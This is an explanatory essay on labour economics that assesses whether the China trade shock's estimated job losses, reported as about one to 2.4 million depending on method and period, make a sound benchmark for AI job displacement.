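# Using the China Trade Shock as a Benchmark for AI Job Displacement

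## The China shock and why it is compared with AI

The China shock is what economists call the surge of Chinese manufactured exports between about 1992 and 2010 and its effect on workers in the countries that bought the goods. In the United States, it closed furniture, textile and electronics plants and eliminated manufacturing jobs. Economists dispute how many, but often estimate 1.5 to 2 million. Most economists had expected the people who lost those jobs to find others before long, but many never did, and in the hardest-hit places the share of adults with a job was still depressed in 2019. "China shock 2.0" refers to a separate episode, today's wave of advanced Chinese exports such as electric cars and batteries.

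By 2026 economists and journalists were using the China shock as a benchmark for how many jobs AI might eliminate and how long the harm might last. Fortune (2026) made the comparison in May but noted that many economists had so far seen little evidence of mass job loss from AI. The headline number leaves out details that affect whether the benchmark is a good one.

### From Deng's tour to the plateau

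In June 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* marked its centenary by predicting which economies would lead the world over the next 25 years. It listed Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe among the leaders and China among the laggards. In *The China Shock* (2016), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, the economists whose work gave the episode its name, regard that skepticism as reasonable for its time. China's inflation was rising, its government had just crushed the Tiananmen protests, and hardliners had taken back control of economic policy.

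The reformers returned in 1992, when Deng Xiaoping, China's senior leader, toured the south to publicize the success of its special economic zones, where foreign companies could import parts, assemble them and export the finished goods with little interference from officials. China had 20 such zones in 1991 and 150 by 2010. Foreign direct investment, which had averaged 0.7 percent of the country's GDP in the 1980s, averaged 4.2 percent over the next two decades, and some 250 million people left farms for cities. Much of China's growth came from catching up with richer countries. It had fallen from 59th to 134th in income per head between 1952 and 1978, so it had a great deal to gain from methods those countries already used.

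*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015, then fell to 14.2 percent in 2018. Its share of the world's other exports barely moved, averaging 2.3 percent. The pressure was therefore almost entirely on factories, and on some far more than others. Between 1991 and 2007, the growth in American imports from China of women's dress shoes and waterproof coats roughly equaled or exceeded what Americans spent on those goods in 1991. For coated fabrics, the growth was close to zero.

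American policy also played a part. Since 1980 the United States had charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most trading partners, now called "normal trade relations" rates. These rates had to be renewed every year, and from 1990 to 2001 the House of Representatives voted annually on whether to revoke them. Had they lapsed, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 percent to 37 percent, and the tariff on toys to 70 percent. Congress made the low rates permanent in October 2000. The change took effect on January 1, 2002, after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001.

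So the law removed the risk of higher tariffs without changing the tariffs importers actually paid. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, argue that this set off a wave of investment in Chinese production. US manufacturing employment had stayed around 18 million since 1965, but it fell by 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007. Pierce and Schott found the steepest falls in the industries where the threatened tariff had been highest. They found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China permanent terms in 1980. Chinese imports explain only part of the fall in employment, and the law explains only part of the rise in imports. Output per worker in Chinese manufacturing was also growing by about 8 percent a year over the same period, as private firms took over capital and labor from state-owned ones.

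The surge in China's exports ended around 2010. From 1991 to 2010, its manufacturing exports grew more than 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, but from 2010 to 2018 they grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's. China's share of US manufacturing imports barely changed in those later years, from 23.4 percent in 2010 to 23.6 percent in 2018. Economists therefore had nearly a decade before the pandemic to see whether the places hit by the imports would recover.

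### Why economists expected workers to adjust

Around 2000, most economists agreed that trade had done little to shrink manufacturing or widen wage gaps in rich countries, and that workers who lost jobs to imports could readily move to regions with more work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson illustrate this reasoning with an example. Suppose Chinese competition closes furniture factories around Hickory, North Carolina. The former furniture workers look for other jobs, some nearby and some in Houston or Miami. Employers in all these places now have more applicants for jobs that require similar skills, so wages for that work fall slightly everywhere, and Hickory ends up no worse off than Houston. On this view, trade could lower the national wage of less-educated workers but should not reduce employment in a particular town.

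The evidence at the time seemed to support this view. Manufacturing's share of American jobs had been falling since 1944, long before China became a major exporter, and most trade in the postwar decades was between rich countries with similar wages. Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, causing alarm, but later research found no effect on employment rates in the American localities that competed with them. Those localities were richer and better educated than the ones that later faced Chinese competition.

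According to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), theory held that workers could adjust by moving in and out of employment, switching from manufacturing to another sector, or leaving for another town, and that the oldest could retire while young people took up different work. All of these adjustments happened, but less than theory had predicted. Few factory workers switched sectors. Workers in exposed areas became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere, perhaps because of family ties or a lack of money, or because similar towns were also struggling.

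In *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* (2026), Hanson writes that economists built their models to capture national effects and so overlooked how tightly particular industries cluster in particular towns. He says they also underrated the damage from losing a factory job, which paid people without a degree better than most alternatives, and assumed that older and less-educated workers would change jobs and homes as readily as young graduates do. Export industries such as finance and technology did add jobs, but mostly in other cities and for other people. American factories did not gain much from selling to China. Between 2000 and 2012, US manufacturing imports from China grew by $292 billion, while exports to China grew by $71 billion.

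That failed forecast is much of the reason the comparison with AI is persuasive. Anyone who now promises that displaced office workers will soon find other work is repeating what economists wrongly predicted about factory workers. But the prediction failed for particular workers in particular towns, and it had held up well enough when the competition came from Japan. The record is a reason to doubt that adjustment will be quick, but it does not show that adjustment always fails.

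### What the numbers count

*Displacement* means losing a job because imports or a technology replaced the work, whether or not the worker finds another. An upholsterer whose plant closes counts as displaced even if she starts at a warehouse the following month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a slightly different definition, counting people aged 20 or over who lost a job because their workplace closed or moved, their position was abolished, or they had too little work to do. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, and 67.6 percent of them were working again in January 2026, according to the Bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026).

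*Gross* job loss counts every job that disappears, and *net* job loss subtracts the jobs that the same cause creates. If imports close a toy plant with 500 workers and the port that unloads the toys hires 200, the gross loss is 500 and the net loss is 300. Comparing a net figure for China with a gross figure for AI overstates AI's job losses relative to China's.

*AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, estimates that layoffs and closures end roughly 30 million American jobs every year even outside recessions. The China shock's two million lost jobs over seven years come to less than 300,000 a year, about 1 percent of that ordinary turnover, and gross losses several times as large would still have been a small part of it. If the losses had been spread evenly across the country, they would have been hard to notice.

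The China shock was not spread evenly, so economists study it by *commuting zone*, a group of counties where most people both live and work. The continental United States has 722 of these zones, including the area around North Hickory. Economists usually measure a zone by its *employment rate*, the share of the working-age population that has a job. This rate can fall even when a zone adds jobs. If a zone has 100,000 working-age people and 70,000 of them have jobs, its rate is 70 percent. If it then gains 5,000 jobs and 10,000 working-age residents, the rate falls to about 68 percent.

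Comparing zones gives a *relative effect*, which is how much worse a heavily exposed place did than a lightly exposed one. The *national effect* is the change in total US employment compared with a world without the shock. Suppose two zones have the same number of jobs and nothing else is changing. If the shock cuts employment by 3 percent in one and 1 percent in the other, the relative effect is 2 points and their combined employment falls by 2 percent. If it cuts employment by 1 percent in one and raises it by 1 percent in the other, the relative effect is again 2 points, but their combined employment doesn't change. A shock that hit every place equally would have no relative effect, even if it eliminated many jobs.

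*Exposure* means something different for each shock. Import exposure measures the actual growth of Chinese imports in the industries that employed a worker or a place's residents. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If AI could halve the time needed for six of a paralegal's ten tasks, the occupation's exposure is 60 percent, whether law firms then hire fewer paralegals or more.

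### The benchmark argument

Set out in full, the argument from the China shock to AI has five premises.

1. **The China shock cost the United States about two million jobs.** Published figures vary with the years and industries covered; MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?*, for example, gives 1 million in manufacturing and 2.4 million overall. "How economists counted the jobs lost to Chinese imports" examines the methods behind such estimates, and "Local losses and national losses" asks whether gains elsewhere canceled some of the loss.

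2. **The harm lasted.** Employment rates in exposed zones were still lower in 2019, nine years after imports leveled off. "How long the damage lasted, for places and for people" tests this premise, and the two halves of its title need separate answers, because a town can recover by attracting new workers while the old ones do not.

3. **AI exposure will turn into job loss in a similar way.** This is the step that produces a number: the forecaster takes the rate at which import exposure became job loss and applies it to AI exposure. EIG objects that nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job itself is at risk. "Turning the China shock into an estimate for AI" works through the conversion.

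4. **The people and places that AI hits are similarly placed.** A furniture worker in a one-industry town had few ways out. If AI mainly affects graduates in large and varied cities, the same number of lost jobs could do less lasting damage. The evidence is in "Which workers and places are exposed, and how well they can adapt".

5. **The cause works similarly.** Autor, Dorn and Hanson lend this some support themselves. Job loss is "presumably" just as scarring when technological change causes it as when imports do, they wrote, in a remark that appears in Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), a plain-language summary of their paper. The remark concerns what happens to a worker after the job has gone. It leaves open how many jobs go in the first place, which may differ when the employer is buying the new technology instead of losing customers to a foreign rival. "A foreign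 competitor or a tool that firms buy" deals with that difference.

If all five hold, AI will eliminate jobs on a scale that can be predicted from the China figures, and many of the people who lose them will still be worse off a decade later. These two predictions can be judged separately. Someone who rejects the conversion from exposure to job loss has no reason to accept the forecast of how many jobs will go, but may still fear that the harm to workers who lose their jobs will last.

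"What employment data show so far, and what they could miss" checks the conclusion against labor market data, and "What the comparison supports and what it does not" assesses the argument as a whole. A lack of visible disruption in the labor market would not quickly settle the question, because damage can take years to measure. Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their first measurements of the local damage from Chinese imports in 2013, twelve years after China joined the WTO and about three years after the import surge had ended.

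## How economists counted the jobs lost to Chinese imports

No government office counted the Americans who lost work to Chinese imports, and a count would have been hard to make. A furniture plant may lay off half its workers because of Chinese imports, a rival in the next state or a new machine. Economists instead compared places and industries that faced a lot of new Chinese competition with others that faced little, and estimated how many more jobs would have existed if the imports had not grown. The estimate depends on the choices they made, and one of those choices cuts the best-known total from two million jobs to one million.

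### Dividing the imports among towns

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, produced the estimate on which most later work builds. They studied 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and had to decide how much Chinese competition each zone faced. Shipping records could not tell them, because a container of Chinese toys ends up in shops all over the country and not in the towns that used to make toys. So they took the national growth in imports of each product and divided it among the places that made that product, in proportion to their workers. A zone with 4 percent of America's toy workers received 4 percent of the growth in toy imports. They did this for 397 manufacturing industries, added up each zone's portions, and divided by the number of people employed in the zone:

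> exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry *j* in zone *i* at the start of the period, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationwide, ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports of the industry's products from China, and Lᵢ is the zone's total employment. The result is in dollars per worker.

In a made-up example, two towns, Alder and Birch, each have 75,000 working-age residents. In each town, 50,000 of them have jobs, including 5,000 in factories. Nationwide, 100,000 people make toys and another 100,000 make machine tools. Over ten years, imports of Chinese toys grow by $5 billion and imports of Chinese machine tools by $1 billion.

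In Alder, half the factory workers make toys and half make machine tools, so the town has 2.5 percent of the national workforce in each industry. Its share of the import growth is $125 million for toys and $25 million for machine tools, a total of $150 million, or $3,000 for each of its 50,000 workers. In Birch, all 5,000 factory workers make machine tools. Its share is 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, which comes to $1,000 per worker. The two towns have equally large factory workforces, but Alder's exposure is three times Birch's.

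Manufacturing's share of employment explained less than a quarter of the differences in exposure among real zones. Autor and colleagues held that share constant in their main estimates, so they compared places with similar shares of manufacturing but different products. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least.

### Why Chinese sales to Japan and Denmark matter

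Imports from China can grow because Chinese factories become cheaper or better and take sales from American ones. They can also grow because Americans want more of a product, in which case American factories sell more of it too. In a housing boom, for example, builders buy more steel from both Chinese and American mills. A plain comparison of import growth with job losses mixes the two cases and makes Chinese competition look less harmful than it was.

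To isolate the import growth that began in China, Autor and colleagues looked at what China was selling to other rich countries. They chose the eight with comparable trade data for the whole period: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese toy sales surge in Spain and Japan at the same time as in the United States, the cause is probably in China rather than a change in American taste.

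The researchers calculated each zone's exposure a second time, replacing US imports from China with Chinese exports to the eight countries. They also used each zone's employment from ten years earlier, in case employers who expected the competition had already begun to cut jobs. They then kept only the part of each zone's actual exposure that the second calculation predicted. Economists call the second measure an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it moves with the suspected cause but should have no other connection to the outcome.

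Without the instrument, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade was associated with a fall of 0.171 percentage points in the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job. With the instrument, the fall was 0.596 points, about three and a half times as large. Autor and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the gap to errors in the local employment data and the rest to the demand problem. Alder's exposure is $2,000 per worker higher than Birch's, so the larger estimate implies that the share falls by 1.19 points more in Alder, or about 890 jobs.

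*You Autor Know* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organization critical of these studies, applies the same estimate to more realistic cases. It compares two hypothetical zones, each with 200,000 working-age residents, a tenth of whom had factory jobs in 2000. One zone is at the 10th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports and the other at the 90th. By 2007 the more exposed zone would have had about 2,700 fewer manufacturing workers than the other, or about one in seven of the factory jobs each had in 2000.

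The method fails if the eight countries and the United States had something in common besides Chinese competition. For example, demand for a product might have risen in all of them at once, as it did for computers. The instrument would then pick up some of that rise in demand, and the estimate would understate the true harm. When Autor and colleagues dropped computers from the data, the estimated effect rose from 0.596 to 0.68 points. It fell to 0.57 without steel, flat glass and cement, which housing booms might have affected, and to 0.51 without clothing, footwear and textiles, so the result does not depend on a few industries.

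The estimate would be too high if new machinery weakened labor-intensive industries in every rich country and China then filled the gap, because automation would have caused some of the losses attributed to China. Autor and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that China's gains look specific to China. Its share of American manufacturing imports from low-income countries rose from 77.4 percent in 1991 to 89.8 percent in 2007, whereas weakness in American industry should have helped other low-income countries too.

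Economists also checked whether the places that later faced Chinese imports had already been in decline. Those places had kept manufacturing jobs somewhat better than others in the 1970s, there was no clear difference in the 1980s, and the losses began when the imports arrived.

### From 0.596 points to 982,000 jobs

Chinese imports grew by $1,839 per American worker between 2000 and 2007. At the estimated 0.596 points per $1,000, that implies a fall of 1.10 percentage points in the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job. The share actually fell by 2.00 points, so by this estimate Chinese imports caused 55 percent of the decline. The mainland United States had an average of 186.5 million people aged 16 to 64 in those years, so a fall of 1.10 points equals about two million manufacturing jobs.

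Autor and colleagues did not adopt two million as their estimate. The 0.596 describes the damage done by imports that grew because of changes in China, but the $1,839 also includes imports that grew because Americans were buying more. By comparing their results with and without the instrument, they calculated that changes in China accounted for 48 percent of the variation in import exposure. They then counted only that part:

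> 186.5 million × 1.839 × 0.00596 × 0.48 ≈ 982,000 jobs

The estimated loss of about 982,000 jobs from 2000 to 2007 accounts for 26 percent of the fall in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. The same calculation for 1990 to 2000, when imports grew by $1,140 per worker, gives 548,000 jobs, or 16 percent of that period's decline. The total for the 17 years is 1.53 million jobs.

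The 48 percent is the least secure number in the calculation. It measures how much of the *difference* in exposure between places came from China's side, but Autor and colleagues apply it to the *average* growth in imports across the country, and the two shares need not be equal. If most of the average growth came from China's own reforms, as the history of the period suggests, then 982,000 is too low. Autor and colleagues fairly describe the reduction as the more conservative choice, but it removes about half the jobs.

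The calculation also assumes that Chinese imports lowered the total number of manufacturing jobs and did not just move them from one zone to another. "Local losses and national losses" examines that assumption. The calculation covers only manufacturing, but the same study found that $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the overall employment rate by 0.77 points, which includes a slight fall in jobs outside manufacturing. The same arithmetic would give a loss of about 1.3 million jobs of all kinds between 2000 and 2007, though the part outside manufacturing is too small to distinguish from zero.

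### Suppliers, customers and local spending

When a toy factory closes, it stops buying plastic, cardboard and trucking, so its suppliers may cut jobs too. Those losses show up in the employment of the factory's commuting zone only if the suppliers are in the same zone. To account for them, Autor, Dorn and Hanson worked with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price on *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), which used data up to 2011 and tried to measure separately the ways imports could add or remove jobs.

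**Direct competition.** The economists compared 392 manufacturing industries instead of places. They measured the growth of Chinese imports as a percentage of what Americans spent on each industry's products in 1991, and used the same eight countries to isolate the growth due to changes in China. Each extra percentage point lowered an industry's employment by about 1.3 percent. They attributed 56 percent of import growth to changes in China, a somewhat higher share than in the earlier study.

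Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that manufacturing would have had 560,000 more jobs in 2011 if Chinese imports had not taken a larger share of the market after 1999. Manufacturing lost 5.8 million jobs in those years, so direct competition from Chinese imports accounts for about a tenth of the loss. The estimate fell to 307,000 when they compared industries only with others in the same broad sector. They think this lower number is probably too low, because imports in one industry may also reduce jobs in related industries. For example, a blouse maker may cut jobs when Chinese dresses arrive.

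Some industries that don't compete with China supply others that do. American iron ore mines, for example, sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, mostly steel mills. The researchers used a 1992 government table of what each industry buys from every other to work out how exposed each industry's customers were to Chinese imports, then its customers' customers, and so on. Counting these links brings the loss between 1999 and 2011 to 1.98 million jobs, with 985,000 in manufacturing and 994,000 outside it. Suppliers account for well over half of this total. With the stricter comparison inside broad sectors, the total drops to 1.27 million.

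Import competition could help or hurt firms that buy from the affected industry. A furniture maker benefits from cheap Chinese hinges, but suffers if the only American firm that made its special hinges goes out of business. Estimates of this effect were imprecise and switched between positive and negative depending on which industries the researchers included. Acemoglu and colleagues left it out of their totals.

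**Local spending and new local jobs.** People who lose their jobs spend less at local shops and on home repairs, so other people lose work too. But other local businesses may expand by hiring the laid-off factory workers. Comparing national industries reveals neither effect, so the researchers went back to the 722 commuting zones. They split each zone's employment into industries exposed to Chinese imports, directly or through their customers, and industries that were not.

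The exposed industries lost 2.35 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The others, including construction, health care and retail, lost only 18,000. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that lower local spending canceled the hiring that economists would otherwise have expected. They could estimate only the net effect of the two forces, so there is no published figure for the jobs lost through lower local spending alone. The near-zero result is also very uncertain, since one standard error for construction and services is about 800,000 jobs when converted at the same rate as the other figures.

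The zone-based total is 2.37 million. The comparison of zones includes local spending but misses suppliers elsewhere, while the comparison of industries includes suppliers anywhere in the country but no effects of spending. Subtracting the 1.98 million from the zone-based total therefore doesn't isolate the effect of local spending. The two ends of the published range, 2.0 to 2.4 million, come from these two incomplete methods. The exposed group behind the 2.35 million also contains industries such as forestry, wholesale trade and repair services, so AEI is wrong to describe that figure as a count of factory jobs.

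### Where "1.5 to 2 million" comes from

The commonly cited figure is 1.5 to 2 million jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. Autor and colleagues give it for manufacturing jobs in their 2025 essay, and many later users probably took it from there. Their own earlier estimate for the same seven years was lower, at 982,000.

The estimate of 1.5 to 2 million lost jobs also seems inconsistent with the essay's statement that the China shock explains about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Manufacturing employment fell by about 3.2 million over that period, from 17.1 million to 13.9 million. A quarter of that is 800,000, while 1.5 to 2 million would be about half to three-fifths.

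Both ends of the range match published results, but for other periods or definitions. The 1.5 million matches the 2013 paper's total for 1990 to 2007. The 2 million matches the same paper's calculation for 2000 to 2007 before the researchers removed imports driven by American demand. It is also close to the 1.98 million that Acemoglu and colleagues found for 1999 to 2011 across all industries, not just manufacturing. The most likely explanation for the popular range is that it combines results from different periods and attaches them to the shortest one.

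Similar mix-ups are common. In MIT News' *Q&A* with Autor, the interviewer says the 2013 paper found that the shock eliminated 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011, but that paper's data end in 2007. The two numbers come from different methods in the 2016 study. MIT Sloan also pairs them. Subtracting one from the other suggests that 1.4 million of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, but the method that produced the 1 million gives an estimate of 994,000.

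The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, has written that Chinese imports caused 55 percent of the manufacturing decline, "translating to" 982,000 jobs. This combines the share from before the reduction with the job count from after it. In another commentary, Cato describes the central estimate as a 10 percent job loss, or 1.2 million jobs. The 10 percent in the 2016 study is a share of the 5.8 million jobs that manufacturing lost, which is fewer than 600,000 jobs.

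The same commentary quotes Autor as calling the 2 million figure "something of an upper bound, as we stress". In 2016, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues had called it a conservative lower bound because it left out losses from lower spending. It could still be too high if jobs created elsewhere in the country made up for some of the jobs lost.

The time window matters as much as the total when the shock is used as a benchmark. The popular figure of two million jobs in seven years works out to almost 300,000 a year, the pace the Economic Innovation Group used in its comparison with ordinary job turnover. The estimate of 982,000 manufacturing jobs over the same seven years works out to 140,000 a year. The economy-wide estimates of 1.98 million and 2.37 million cover the twelve years from 1999 to 2011, or about 165,000 and 200,000 a year. Judged by the researchers' own estimates, a benchmark built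 on the popular figure overstates the yearly pace by about 40 to 100 percent. It is well documented, with the qualifications already described, that Chinese competition eliminated about a million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and two million or somewhat more jobs in the whole economy between 1999 and 2011.

### Why 55 percent does not mean four million jobs

In 2021, Autor and colleagues extended their data to 2019 and attributed a larger share of the losses to Chinese competition. They estimated that it had lowered the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the fall since 2000. The figure in the working-paper version was 59.3 percent. The 2013 study also included a 55 percent estimate, but the match is a coincidence. That estimate covered 2000 to 2007, and the researchers had replaced it with 26 percent as their preferred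 estimate.

Applying the new share, 55 to 59 percent, to the 5.8 million manufacturing jobs lost between 1999 and 2011 gives more than three million jobs. Measuring the loss from an earlier peak in factory employment can raise the result to four million.

The percentage, however, applies to a ratio, not to a number of jobs. Like a growing zone's employment rate, this ratio can fall while nobody loses a job. The American working-age population grew by about 16 million between 2000 and 2007 alone, so part of the ratio's national decline happened this way. In such cases, imports may have had a real effect by keeping factories from growing along with the population, but no worker was displaced.

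Even a literal conversion, taking 1.54 percent of the 178.7 million working-age people in 2000, gives about 2.8 million, well short of four million. A later, larger population would raise the figure somewhat. The conversion also assumes that the difference between more and less exposed places equals the national loss, but Autor and colleagues caution in the 2021 paper that such comparisons identify only the relative effect. The 55 percent is best read as a measure of how strongly Chinese competition affected the places that faced it, and it should not be multiplied by a count of lost jobs.

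### The estimates compared

All of these estimates are net, because they start from changes in the number of people employed. A worker who moves from a failing furniture maker to a surviving one, for example, does not change the industry's total. When Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) first circulated their study, they described the 2.0 to 2.4 million as "net job losses". But each figure is net only of the new jobs that its method could detect, so none subtracts all the jobs that trade with China may have created elsewhere in the country.

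| Source | Jobs lost | Period | Sectors covered | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, 2013 | 548,000 | 1990–2000 | Manufacturing | Net within manufacturing |
| Autor and colleagues, 2013 | 982,000 | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing | Net within manufacturing |
| Autor and colleagues, 2013 | 1.53 million | 1990–2007 | Manufacturing | Net within manufacturing |
| Autor and colleagues, 2013, counting all import growth | About 2 million | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing | Net within manufacturing |
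| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016, direct competition only | 560,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing | Net within each industry |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016, with suppliers | 985,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing | Net within each industry |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016, with suppliers | 1.98 million | 1999–2011 | All industries, except most of government | Net within each industry |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016, by commuting zone | 2.37 million | 1999–2011 | All industries, except most of government | Net of new jobs in the same zone |
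| Autor and colleagues, 2021 | No job count; 1.54 points, or 55 percent of the fall in the ratio | 2000–2019 | Manufacturing jobs as a share of the working-age population | Net within manufacturing |
| Autor and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5 to 2 million | Given as 2000–2007 | Manufacturing | Probably net; appears to combine several of the totals above |

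## Local losses and national losses

The estimates of one or two million jobs lost to Chinese imports all come from comparing more and less exposed places or industries and scaling the difference up to the whole country. Some critics think the difference was smaller than the original papers found. Others accept the difference but deny that it implies a national loss, because trade with China may also have created jobs that such a comparison cannot detect.

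### Why a local gap does not give a national total

Alder and Birch, the invented towns from the last section, each started with 50,000 jobs. Over ten years, imports grew by $3,000 per worker in Alder and by $1,000 in Birch. Suppose that Alder ends up with 2,000 fewer jobs than Birch and that nothing but trade with China has changed. The towns differ by $2,000 of imports per worker, so each $1,000 goes with 1,000 fewer jobs. This figure is rounder and larger than the real estimates. At that rate, Alder has lost 3,000 jobs and Birch 1,000, for a total of 4,000.

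Autor and colleagues reached their national total in the same way. This method works only if trade with China had no effect on jobs in a town that faced no Chinese competition. But cheap imports may also leave households everywhere with more money to spend on other things. If that creates 2,000 jobs in each town, Alder loses 1,000 jobs overall and Birch gains 1,000. The gap between them is still 2,000, but the two towns together have no net job loss.

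| Jobs that trade creates in each town alike | Alder ends with | Birch ends with | Gap | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | −4,000 |
| 2,000 | 49,000 | 51,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3,500 | 50,500 | 52,500 | 2,000 | +3,000 |

The same point in symbols:

> change in jobsᵢ = a − b × exposureᵢ

Here *b* is the number of jobs a town loses for each $1,000 of imports per worker, and *a* is the effect of trade with China that is the same in every town. Subtracting Birch from Alder cancels *a*, so the difference between them can be used to calculate *b* but not *a*. Economists call *a* the missing intercept, and leaving it out of a national total amounts to assuming it is zero.

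The true value could be positive or negative. Cheaper goods and parts would raise it, but laid-off workers in Alder would buy less from Birch, which would lower it. We can't even infer from the gap that Alder lost jobs, because in the last row of the table it gained 500 and Birch gained more.

### Is the local gap smaller than first thought?

In *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018; journal version 2022), Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel worked out when the method of Autor and colleagues gives a trustworthy answer. They treat the 397 manufacturing industries as the experiment because Chinese factories improved faster in some industries than in others, for reasons unrelated to conditions in American towns. The clean test therefore compares industries within the same period.

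The original calculation also compared periods. Chinese exports grew much faster after 2000 than in the 1990s, and American manufacturing also shrank faster after 2000. The calculation attributed that acceleration to China, although faster automation, or anything else that hurt factories in general, would have produced the same pattern. When Borusyak and colleagues allowed for a separate manufacturing trend in each period, the estimated effect of $1,000 of imports per worker fell from 0.596 percentage points to 0.267, a drop of 55 percent. A stricter comparison within ten broad sectors gave 0.252. They also found no sign that the exposed places had already been losing factory jobs two decades earlier, which supports the method.

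Replacing 0.596 with 0.267 in the calculation that produced 982,000 lost manufacturing jobs lowers the estimate to about 440,000. That may be too low, because the adjustment removes everything that hurt manufacturing as a whole after 2000. If Chinese competition hurt nearly all factories, for instance by discouraging investment, the adjustment removes that harm too, which is the missing intercept problem again, this time within manufacturing.

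The contrast between periods also explains an odd result that AEI reports. Jonathan Rothwell estimated the effect separately for 1990–2000 and 2000–2007, and both estimates were smaller than the combined one, by 63 and 21 percent. An average of the two would fall between them, but the combined estimate also reflected the difference between the periods. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017) replied that Rothwell's analysis had fundamental flaws. Borusyak and colleagues, using different controls, also found smaller effects in each period than in the combined estimate.

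Scott Winship, who wrote the AEI essay, lists further revisions. One counts only the value added in China, which excludes, for example, American parts inside Chinese goods, and this makes the gap between typical places about 55 percent smaller. Another, by Chaisemartin and Lei, produced estimates so imprecise that two of the three were positive. Winship supposes that making all the corrections at once would shrink the effect more than any single one does. But some corrections overlap, so their reductions cannot simply be multiplied together. For example, a study that looks at only one period has already dropped the contrast that Borusyak and colleagues removed.

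### Factories that became offices

In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records of nearly every private workplace outside farming. They compared 1997 with 2007, both years in which the Bureau conducted its full economic census and asked each workplace for its main activity. Between censuses, the Bureau often has to infer a workplace's industry.

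They found that places facing more competition from Chinese imports lost factory jobs and gained service jobs. On average, the imports cut manufacturing employment growth by 0.55 percentage points a year and raised service employment growth by 0.40 points. Services employ more than three times as many people as manufacturing, so the combined effect on local jobs was slightly positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

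About 40 percent of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main business, often to research, management or wholesale. A company might send its production to China and keep its designers and sales staff at the old site. The site then counts as a service workplace, and all the jobs it had before count as lost manufacturing jobs, including those of people who never left. These workplaces shrank on average, so some of the jobs did disappear.

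Bloom and colleagues trace their disagreement with Autor to three choices: a newer industry classification, imports measured against the size of each product's market instead of per worker, and a starting year other than 2000. Changing the classification alone cut the estimated effect on manufacturing by about a quarter. They say none of the choices is "necessarily right or wrong", but they think their own suit the data better.

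Winship notes that using the 1997–2007 window instead of the original periods lowers the manufacturing effect by 58 percent, which implies a smaller job loss. Bloom and colleagues attribute about 25 percent of the manufacturing decline to China, and Autor's preferred estimate was 26 percent for 2000 to 2007. Manufacturing employment fell by roughly a fifth, from about 17 million, over the decade Bloom and colleagues studied, so a quarter of the fall is around 850,000 jobs. The larger disagreement is over whether service jobs replaced the lost jobs.

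In well-educated areas, including much of the West Coast and the big cities, gains in service jobs outweighed the factory losses and added 0.53 percent a year to total employment. In the less-educated manufacturing areas of the Midwest and South, service gains barely offset the losses. Job growth in the two groups differed by about one percentage point a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that the China shock explains half of that difference.

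When they counted people by where they lived instead of where they worked, they also found that exposure to Chinese imports lowered the employment rate and raised both unemployment and the share of people outside the labor force. They think the most likely explanation is that more people commuted in from other areas, since the difference between the two counts came entirely from the well-educated places. An exposed city could therefore keep its number of jobs while fewer of its residents worked. This is consistent with what Autor and colleagues found about employment rates.

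None of this evidence measures the missing intercept. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot trace effects from one local labor market to another, and their estimates, like Autor's, compare more exposed places with less exposed ones.

### Cheaper parts and growing exports

Acemoglu and colleagues' totals leave out the effect of cheap Chinese parts on the American firms that bought them. Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei and two co-authors (2018) tried to measure it by separating imports that compete with American products from imports that American firms use. *The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages*, from Stanford's center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), summarizes their results. Employment fell by nearly 2 percent a year in firms that competed directly with China, and it also fell in firms that supplied those competitors. Firms that bought cheaper inputs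 hired enough to more than offset both losses, for a net gain of 1.27 percent a year. According to AEI, most of the new jobs were outside manufacturing, in businesses that bought goods such as computers and office equipment.

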